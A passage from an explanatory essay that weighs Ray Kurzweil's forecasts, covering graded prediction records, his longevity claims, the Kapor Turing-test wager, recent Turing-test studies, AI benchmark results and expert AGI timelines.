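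His cost estimate for a human emulation is lower than the roughly $100 billion he calculates for the first human connectome alone at today's equipment prices. The late-2040s date therefore already depends on large savings. He does not expect AI to shorten the schedule dramatically, because much of the work involves handling tissue, and chemistry limits its speed.

Neuroscientists in general expect emulation to take much longer. The 2025 survey that put the first human emulation at around 2125 also gave median estimates of about 2045 for the worm and 2065 for a mouse. Most respondents do not work on emulation, so they may know less than Schons about recent progress in mapping, but they also have less reason to hope for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's "before mid-century" agrees with Schons's central estimate for a human brain, though they based theirs on computer prices and he based his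 mainly on the cost of data.

Kurzweil's dates are earlier than all of these. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected nanobots to be scanning brains from the inside in the 2020s and effective software models of human intelligence by the middle of that decade. He called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a person. As of late 2026, no such nanobots exist, and the most detailed brain maps still come from slicing dead tissue. The models he expected from brain research do not exist even for a mouse.

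Kurzweil's uploading date has not yet passed, but it is about a decade earlier than Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulations, a less ambitious goal. Schons expects these emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would lack the memories and personality of a particular person, which Kurzweil's upload would have to preserve.

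## How Kurzweil's past forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and uploading are still in the future, but many of his other dates have passed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He later graded the 2009 set himself and gave it a score twice as high as independent volunteers did.

### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He graded 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

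Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within the next year or two. He argued that he had made his predictions by decade, and that his critics had thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not a few years. In a film he made about the Singularity, a machine fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, and he asks whose view of the future would then have been right.

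That is a fair reply to someone who said it would never happen. But Kurzweil also writes that he began forecasting to time his own inventions, because most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. For that purpose, an error of three or four years matters a great deal.

Kurzweil had graded the same book before. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total.

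### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a less personal verdict. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he first graded ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 and found five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. He then split the full set into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future.

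Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them returned grades. Each received the statements in a different random order so that people who stopped early would not all grade the same ones. One volunteer graded all 172, and another graded only ten. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those 34 graded every statement.

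| | 2009 predictions | 2019 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grades given | 531 | 3,078 |
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also includes the 2009 figures, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* also includes the 2019 figures. Both sets of figures are shares of all the grades, not of the predictions, so people who graded more statements count for more. Weighting the nine volunteers equally changed the 2009 figures by only about one percentage point.

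Volunteers in the 2020 exercise agreed with one another moderately well. They graded each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and the standard deviation of a statement's grades averaged 0.97. It would have been 1.4 if the grades had been spread evenly, and 2 if half the volunteers had answered "true" and half "false".

A second group, volunteers on the volunteering website Youtopia, graded the 2009 predictions more harshly, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong trusts this result less because these volunteers chose which statements to grade. Neither group was a random sample of the public or a panel of engineers.

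### Why the scores differ

Kurzweil counted some late predictions as correct, but this explains little of the gap between the 86% he gave himself and the volunteers' 42%. Armstrong also allowed two extra years, counting anything that had come true by 2011. Kurzweil would still have given himself 78% without the 12 predictions he called "essentially correct."

Vague wording matters more. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and graded this correct because he counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He points out that the full passage describes devices that make phone calls and give directions. But many readers in 1999 would have pictured a laptop, and laptops still had keyboards in 2009. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by including the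 printer on the desk, and expected that counting the extra cores inside each processor would take the total past twelve.

In the companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. Even this test doesn't settle the keyboard question, because a company that stopped putting keyboards on its laptops would have failed, while one that stopped putting them on its phones might have done very well.

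Kurzweil also gave himself credit for products that had barely reached the market. He had predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones. The first apps he cited came out in June and October 2009, and he conceded that people could dispute how common they were. He defended his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use by pointing to image sensors and similar devices, and in the same passage cited analysts who expected one main type of these chips to have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

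Kurzweil's score also depends on what counts as one prediction. The same book yielded 108, 147 or 172 predictions, depending on who divided it up and when. One volunteer complained about a pair of statements on roads. The first, that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel, was false, and the second, that local roads were still mostly conventional, was true but hardly a forecast. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score. All five of the 2019 statements that every volunteer marked false concern virtual reality, so one misjudgement counted against him five times.

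In grading his own predictions, Kurzweil knew what he had meant but also had an interest in the result. Some volunteers may not have known about niche products such as the military displays he mentions, which project images onto the eye. But even if every "cannot decide" for 2009 had gone his way, he would have scored only 54%. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". That seems about right for the 2009 predictions, but it is generous for the 2019 ones.

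### Four predictions in detail

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases recorded almost every move they made. The volunteers gave this prediction an average grade of 1.4, and it clearly came true. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for a billion users in 2016. In December 2019, *The New York Times* described a leaked file of 50 billion location records from the phones of 12 million Americans. Armstrong thought the prediction was far from obvious in 1999.

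Kurzweil also expected an "all-enveloping tactile environment" to be widely available and fully convincing by 2019. It would let people touch each other at a distance, and he thought many would prefer it to meeting in person. Every volunteer marked this prediction false. The virtual-reality headsets sold that year provided sight and sound, but their touch feedback was mostly limited to controllers that vibrated in the hand.

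Kurzweil's prediction about supercomputers came true late. He predicted that by 2009 the best machine would perform 20 million billion calculations a second, the same figure as his estimate for the human brain. The fastest computer at the end of that year, Jaguar in Tennessee, reached 1.76 million billion on the standard test, about an eleventh as much. When a critic called the prediction "laughably wrong", Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building Sequoia, which would reach the target in 2012. Sequoia had that theoretical peak when it became the world's fastest computer in June 2012, but it reached only 16 million billion on the test. A Chinese machine passed 20 million billion a year later. The forecast was three or four years early, which supports Kurzweil's view of the trend but not his claim that the trend is precise enough to time things by.

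The statement that drew the most "cannot decide" answers was Kurzweil's prediction that by 2019 it would be "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. There is no sensible way to score it. Kurzweil did not say who would have to recognise this. Anatomists already knew much of it, since in 1909 Korbinian Brodmann had divided the cortex into dozens of areas by the arrangement of their cells. If "regions" includes areas of the cortex, the prediction is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's later claim that all of the neocortex runs the same algorithm.

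### Adding a year every year

Kurzweil's boldest medical forecast concerns what the campaigner Aubrey de Grey calls longevity escape velocity, the point past which medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passed. A 65-year-old with 20 years left would then still have at least 20 left at 66.

In *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (2006), Kurzweil based his optimism on information technology, which he said included our knowledge of biology and was doubling in power every year. The Washington Times (2009) asked him about a *Lancet* report predicting that more than half of babies born at the time would live to 100. He called the estimate "absurd" because he thought it far too low.

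The date of 2024 comes from a talk Kurzweil gave by video to a conference on life extension. Metro Silicon Valley's *The Methuselah Manifesto* quotes him saying that people were "about 15 years away" from gaining more than a year of remaining life expectancy every year. The article places the talk three weeks after the launch of Singularity University, which opened in 2009. He predicted only that remaining life expectancy would be rising that fast by 2024, not that old people would become young again.

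Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose by only six months in fifteen years, from 78.5 years in 2009 to 79.0 in 2024. It did rise by just over a year in 2022, but only because deaths from Covid-19 fell. The *Lancet* report may have been too optimistic as well. In 2024 Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. They thought no more than 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself.

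Kurzweil has moved this date, although he has never moved his 2029 date. In a 2013 interview, excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*, he said that baby boomers need to hang on for "another 15 years", or until 2028. In a more recent piece for Fortune, he gives a date of around 2030, and the headline of a Korean report on his April 2026 talk mentions 2032. The date has slipped by eight years in the past seventeen.

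The forecast has also become harder to test. In Fortune, Kurzweil says that only "the most diligent and informed people" will reach escape velocity by 2030. National statistics can't confirm or refute a claim about such a small group, and nobody will know how long its members had left to live until most of them have died.

### What a hit rate leaves out

Anyone can get a high score by predicting that the sun will rise. To judge whether Kurzweil has any special skill, one would need to know how often an ordinary well-informed person in 1999 would have been right about the same things. If h is his hit rate and b is that person's, a common measure of skill is

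skill = (h − b) / (1 − b)

This skill score is zero if he does no better than the baseline and one if he is always right. With the volunteers' figure of 42%, his skill would be 0.17 against a baseline of 30% and negative against a baseline of 50%. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. When commenters asked what the chance rate was, he answered that there was no decent way to establish one.

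One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed measuring a baseline by having non-experts say in advance which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agreed with. This comparison would still underrate Kurzweil somewhat, since thinking of a prediction is harder than agreeing with one. Another commenter thought he had marked his own opinions in the margins of the 1999 book as a schoolboy, and hoped the copy was still at home.

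The number of predictions is misleading too, because many of them depend on the same trend. If n predictions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for Kurzweil's list. If it were only 0.1, his 172 statements would be worth about ten, and the standard error of the 42% would be about 16 percentage points instead of 4.

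His successes are also mostly in the field he knows best. A commenter who looked through the 2019 list in 2020 thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. For example, speech recognition and translation apps had arrived, but carbon nanotube chips had not. Alex Knapp of Forbes reviewed the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong. The New Atlantis picked out one from his review that was not about technology, Kurzweil's forecast of continued economic expansion. The American economy shrank in 2009, although it was still nearly a fifth larger than in 1999.

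Phone makers can sell a new model every year and quickly find out whether it works, but a drug usually takes about a decade to get through trials, and a treatment for ageing would take even longer to prove. Kurzweil argues that medicine has become an information technology and will now improve exponentially. Part of medicine has improved that way. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. But the number of new drugs per researcher fell for decades as sequencing improved, so the savings on sequencing did not make cures cheaper.

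Kurzweil says his law doesn't apply to razors because they "are not (yet) an information technology". He limits it to information technology because storing or sending a bit takes almost no material or energy. That is a good reason to expect rapid progress in sequencing genomes or storing brain scans, but a much weaker reason to expect it in treating patients or slicing brains. A good record on portable computers is therefore weak evidence for his forecasts about medicine or brain simulation.

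### When people expect human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made by many people since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. This is weak evidence that people choose a date close enough to be interesting but far enough away that a wrong prediction won't embarrass them soon. Armstrong and Sotala also rejected a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

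Kurzweil's fixed date of 2029, which was 30 years away when he first published it, fits the main pattern poorly.

The study's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but they had already repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

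Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Predictions by | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The differences do not show which group knows most. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so those in the first group may have been optimistic before they became experts.

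### Sceptics who gave dates

Some people who expected less from technology than Kurzweil did also made dated predictions, and several were badly wrong. In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking system, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. In the 1980s, Kurzweil had foreseen a worldwide network of people and information.

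Sceptics have made the same kind of mistake about AI. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for one to beat people at the board game Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months, but this was a poor guide to how later programs would play. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned partly by playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Hut was out by at least 80 years, a larger error than any Kurzweil has yet made about computing. Theodore Modis, who criticised Kurzweil's curves, also greatly underestimated future internet use and transistor counts.

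Other sceptics did well. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimism of AI researchers such as Herbert Simon, who wrote that year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Armstrong and colleagues note that Dreyfus had no background in computing and would have seemed less reliable than Simon, yet he was right that the early successes would lead to disappointment. Dreyfus was less accurate about chess, and lost a game to a program in 1967. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet, though a computer beat him 4–0 in 1989.

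These cases are famous because the forecasters were so clearly right or wrong, so they are not a fair sample for estimating the sceptics' hit rate and comparing it with Kurzweil's. He made a similar complaint about his own critics, one of whom had listed eight of his 147 predictions, three as accurate and five as false. Most of his scientific critics have never published a list of dated forecasts that anyone could grade.

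## The wager on 2029 and the progress of AI

In 2002 one critic, Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first public wager of the Long Now Foundation, a group that encourages long-term thinking. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) puts the stakes at $20,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if he wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

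### The rules

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the contest. Kurzweil and Kapor sit on a three-person committee and together choose the third member, whose views fall between theirs. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges do not know and who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. A session has at least three trials. Any candidate may invent a life story, but judges and foils may not use machine intelligence.

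To pass, the computer has to do two things:

1. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The scoring is kinder to the computer than the length of the interviews suggests. If each judge independently takes it for a person with probability p, at least two of the three do so with probability

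3p² − 2p³

A judge who knows that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, but cannot tell which, picks the computer a quarter of the time, so p is 0.75 and the computer meets the first condition about 84% of the time. If each judge identified the computer half the time, twice as often as by guessing, it would still meet that condition in half the trials. A computer indistinguishable from the foils would also meet the ranking condition at least half the time, since two of the four candidates always rank high enough.

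Kurzweil can call for a test session before 2029 if he raises the money, and a single pass by any machine wins him the bet against Kapor. The two-hour interview and the committee's freedom to choose skilled judges make the test hard for a computer.

### Kapor's reasons and Kurzweil's

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argues that human thought depends on having a body, living in physical surroundings and feeling emotions, which he considers at least as basic as reasoning. He says a computer has none of these and so cannot have human experiences. He accepts that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or win *Jeopardy!*, as Watson did nine years later. But he thinks a smart judge could expose it by asking about experiences that every person has.

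Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading. Kapor answered that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they learn this way is tacit, meaning nobody writes it down. He argued that a computer that had read a whole library would be an "idiot savant", and that a judge would notice what it did not know.

He also doubted that information processing fully describes what a conscious brain does. Hormones affect emotion, emotion affects thought, and scientists knew very little about how the brain and the hormone system interact. He compared the metaphor of the brain as a computer to earlier ones, such as the heart as a pump and the brain as a telephone switchboard, and expected another to replace it. The heart is a poor example for his argument because it is a pump, and surgeons have kept patients alive with artificial hearts.

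According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil's main reason was his usual argument that reverse-engineering the brain would supply the software.

### Turing tests so far

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at an event in London after five-minute conversations. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%, so they announced that it had passed the Turing test. They took this figure from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, not his criterion for passing. Kurzweil had bet money that a machine would pass, but he posted a transcript of a conversation with Goostman and found it lacking. He expected a long period of dubious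 claims like this one.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, produced much better evidence, and released their first results in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games involving 284 people, some of them undergraduates and the rest recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

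Some of the language models received instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The study also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether the interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
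|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators would have chosen the machine as the human half the time if they were guessing or if its imitation were perfect. They chose GPT-4.5 with a persona more often than the real people because it fitted their idea of what a person sounds like. It also had instructions that its human opponents lacked, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people who played the same shy teenager might have done equally well.

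The researchers then repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Even with the extra time, the interrogators did no better than chance against either language model.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran longer games in Finnish, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They preregistered a prediction that a model would do worse in a language that supplies far less of its training data, but the prediction was wrong. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and another participant. Of the 36, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 chose ChatGPT and three were undecided.

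These games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked a median of only five questions, and each judge was also answering someone else's questions. With so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing because its judges did not do significantly better than chance, a condition that is easier to meet in a small experiment. GPT-4.5's result does not have this problem, because GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups.

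| | Wager | Jones and Bergen, longer test | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 hours with each candidate | 15 minutes with both candidates at once | 30–100 minutes with both candidates at once |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Paid online participants | Volunteers from a university's database |
| Human opponents | Three | One | One |
| To pass | Fool two judges and rank with the foils | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance |

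The typical conversation in the 15-minute test had 22 messages. A two-hour interview at the same pace would have 176. Jones and Bergen write that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding, and that experts in AI or psychology might be harder to fool.

No published test has yet met the wager's rules, and the bet appears to be still open. Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, 524 people answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85% in September 2025. A copy of Barnett's (2020) question still showed 85% a month later. It also showed that forecasters on a related question expected an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in May 2029. That date leaves a large chance that no AI will pass by the end of 2029, so forecasters may think the wager's test is easier.

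### Whether a machine needs experience to pass

Kapor's advice to judges would not have helped much in San Diego, where asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so at least some of the knowledge Kapor considered tacit was in the text that language models learn from.

Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier experiment with rock climbers that went better for him. The model knew the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers could question it about something they had all been through, whereas almost anyone can describe being in love.

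Kapor also had in mind "a smart judge bent on exposing it", and most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did not behave like one. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. In Finland, half the judges began by looking for human-sounding language, such as slang and missing commas. Judgements based on this were wrong more often than right. Judges who probed for the known weaknesses of language models did better. Kapor would have a better chance if the committee chose judges with practice at this.

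The results also weaken the case for using the test to measure intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it could write programs and pass exams. Not knowing something was a good sign that a witness was human, so a knowledgeable machine has to feign ignorance. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Kurzweil treated a pass as proof of human-level intelligence, but these results suggest that passing a short test proves much less.

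### What AI could do by late 2026

Mathematics is a more direct test. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong models. The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4, which Epoch had reissued with 43 problems instead of 50 in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. Neither the revision nor OpenAI's involvement could account for most of such a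 large improvement.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released the games in March 2026, it reported that the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The 62.7% is the fairer score for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but customers can use OpenAI's features too, so the 99.9% measures what the whole system can do. The foundation did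 not claim that Astra was human-level AI.

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times skilled people on each task and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks cannot give reliable values above 16 hours, so it is hard to say how far the newest models exceed that length. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, which much office work lacks.

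These results contradict some definite claims. Kapor thought it unlikely that a machine could "weave things together in new ways" as people do, and a machine that solves unfamiliar research problems in mathematics does at least some of that. Allen and Greaves were wrong that such software required a deep science of cognition first. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022 that language models would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, language models could correctly answer what happens to the object.

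None of these systems simulates a brain, and their developers did not get the designs from brain scans. This makes no difference to the bet, because the rules allow any kind of nonbiological machine.

### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who asked Kurzweil for a working model in 2012, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable outside the situations they learned from. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026) reports that in September he disputed the claim that Astra was human-level AI.

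METR's headline figures show why reliability matters, because they describe tasks that a model fails half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If h is the length of task it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

For h = 16 hours, the formula gives 80% success on tasks of about five hours, but 99% success only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Someone who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 would find the machine far less impressive than they would expect from the 16-hour figure.

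Models can be less reliable than the formula implies. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but tasks of only 27 minutes 80% of the time. The formula would have given 93 minutes for the 80% success rate.

Marcus's opponents can answer that reliability is improving too. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's figure for 80% success was doubling about every four months. People also make mistakes, and organisations cope by having someone review the work. But reviewing a machine's work can take an expert a long time, so review helps most where mistakes are easy to spot, as in programming and formal mathematics.

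Unlike most critics, Marcus has given a date. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery and learning almost any new video game within hours. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that at least the video-game task may be achievable.

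### LeCun on experience, and work in the physical world

LeCun's argument against language models is close to Kapor's. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to human intelligence. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data.

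In 2024 LeCun gave a numerical version of the argument. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. This ratio depends heavily on the assumed rate, and the 2006 estimate of 10 million bits a second for each retina would reduce it to about seven. Much of what the eyes send is also repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to reason well. LeCun could reply that they still touch and move things, which a language model does not.

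His case is strongest in robotics. In December 2025 the winners of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which a simulated robot does 50 household jobs, scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished jobs. That was five months after language models did so well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though robots may have improved since.

Open-ended intellectual work also remains difficult for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that a system can carry out every step of a project and still reach conclusions that experts reject. Metaculus forecasters drew a similar distinction in October 2025, when they expected AI to pass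 the Kapor test but gave it only a 13% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website before 2030.

### How the definition changes the date

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when they expected human-level AI. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition required AI to outperform professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median date was 2050. A separate group of people with excellent forecasting records gave 2047.

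Those dates are conditional on human-level AI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at only 40%. The institute suspects that its experts are too cautious, because recent models have done better on benchmarks than the typical expert predicted.

Metaculus has two questions about when human-level AI will arrive. For "weakly general AI", one system has to pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well in the maths section of the SAT and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the more demanding "first general AI system", it has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer exam questions, write programs and control a robot that assembles a model car. In July 2026 the forecasters expected weakly general AI in August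 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

AI Impacts has shown that wording can matter even more. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, it asked one randomly chosen group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should have been similar. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second gave a 50% chance by 2116.

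| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI, including a robot | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |

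The definitions do not explain all the differences between these forecasts, because different people made them. But AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, and its two dates are still 69 years apart, so most of that gap must come from how people respond to the wording. This is a reason not to take either date very literally.

Some forecasters don't define AGI. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and judged two of last year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Without a definition, he has no way to grade this one. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think even superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027.

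Kurzweil is writing a book called *AGI Has Arrived!* for publication in 2029, according to 이. In a 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, he set a fairly demanding standard for human-level AI, saying that it generally means matching the most skilled people in a field and that machines would do so in most respects by 2029. He allowed a few more years for some skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. This standard is much closer to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition than to the Turing test he bet on, and under it his forecast is about 21 years earlier than that of the institute's experts.

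## Whether human-level machines would bring a singularity by 2045

Even if Kurzweil is right that machines will reach human level by 2029, a great deal would have to happen in the next sixteen years to bring a singularity by 2045. He expects most of it to come from people connecting their brains to machines. Many people who now talk about a singularity expect it to come from AI that designs better AI, with no change to human brains. Physical and medical obstacles could delay the first route. The second depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

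### Nanobots in the brain

In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots in the brain's capillaries to provide convincing virtual reality by about 2030, and the machine part of people's intelligence to outweigh the biological part during the 2030s. In his 2024 book, he expects nanobots to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, so the date of the merger has hardly moved. His claim about its result is now much smaller. He wrote in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, whereas he now speaks of a millionfold expansion, although the two figures measure different quantities.

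The physicist Richard Jones attacked the engineering in *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture*, an article for IEEE Spectrum in 2008. Designers of nanobots often imagined ordinary machinery, with gears and bearings, shrunk to the size of molecules. Jones argued that physics at that scale is too different. Small parts stick together, friction wastes a lot of energy, and the surface atoms of a tiny component may rearrange themselves and spoil its shape. Heat also makes everything shake. The average size of the shaking is

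x = √(k_B T / κ)

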